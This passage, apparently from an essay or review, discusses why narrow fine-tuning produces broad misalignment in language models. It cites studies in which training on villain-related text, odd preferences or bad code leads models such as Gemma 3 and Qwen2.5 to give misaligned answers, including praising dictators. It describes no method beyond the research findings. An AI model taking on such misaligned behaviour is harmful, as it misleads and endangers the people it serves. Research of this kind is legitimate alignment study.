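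To predict the descriptions it learns from well, a language model has to learn that people described as prepared are usually described as sympathetic too. An efficient way to store many such links is a single internal variable, H, for how favourably a text portrays someone. When the model plays a character, it produces behaviour that fits the portrayal, so H affects what the character does as well as how others describe it. Intervening on H would change both preparedness and sympathy, and would correctly show a common cause in the model, even though there was none in the people described.

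In a related argument, Nadaf argues that training gives the model a representation of who is writing, because authors' traits are correlated across subjects, and that bad examples in one subject shift this representation for all subjects. The persona selection model relies on a similar assumption, that someone who does one bad thing is more likely to do another. Both arguments work equally well whether bad traits actually go together in people or writers only portray them that way.

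Fiction is a likely source of such portrayals. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misalignment features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation, including descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites. A novelist can make a villain cruel, vain and dishonest whether or not these traits occur together in real people. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did. Up to 10.4 per cent of Gemma 3's answers were then misaligned, compared with 4.0 per cent when the starting documents were random. The content of the documents evidently matters, but the experiment did not distinguish the effect of real correlations between traits from that of the writers' opinions.

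Li and colleagues found a more suggestive result with a dataset that trains a model to express unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment direction from this dataset had a similarity of .80 to the one from bad medical advice. Odd taste in music harms nobody, and the most obvious thing it shares with dangerous medical advice is that people disapprove of both. But Li and colleagues attribute the match to both datasets being conversational. When they rewrote the preferences as code, the similarity to medical advice fell to −.12.

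The link between good traits might also come from later training, when developers reward models for being honest, polite and safe at once. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from a model that had already been through this stage, and suggests looking for it in a model that has not. Finding it there would be evidence that the link comes from human writing.

Peabody's sets of adjectives could provide a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune a model to be stingy and then see how it handles money in other situations. If the behaviour itself generalises, the model should become thrifty, which most people approve of. If disapproval generalises, it may become extravagant instead, since people dislike that too. Nadaf also proposes training models from the start on text in which authors' traits are less correlated, for instance where charming characters are often dishonest and rude ones often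 generous. If the inherited-evaluation argument is right, training such a model on bad code should no longer lead it to praise dictators.
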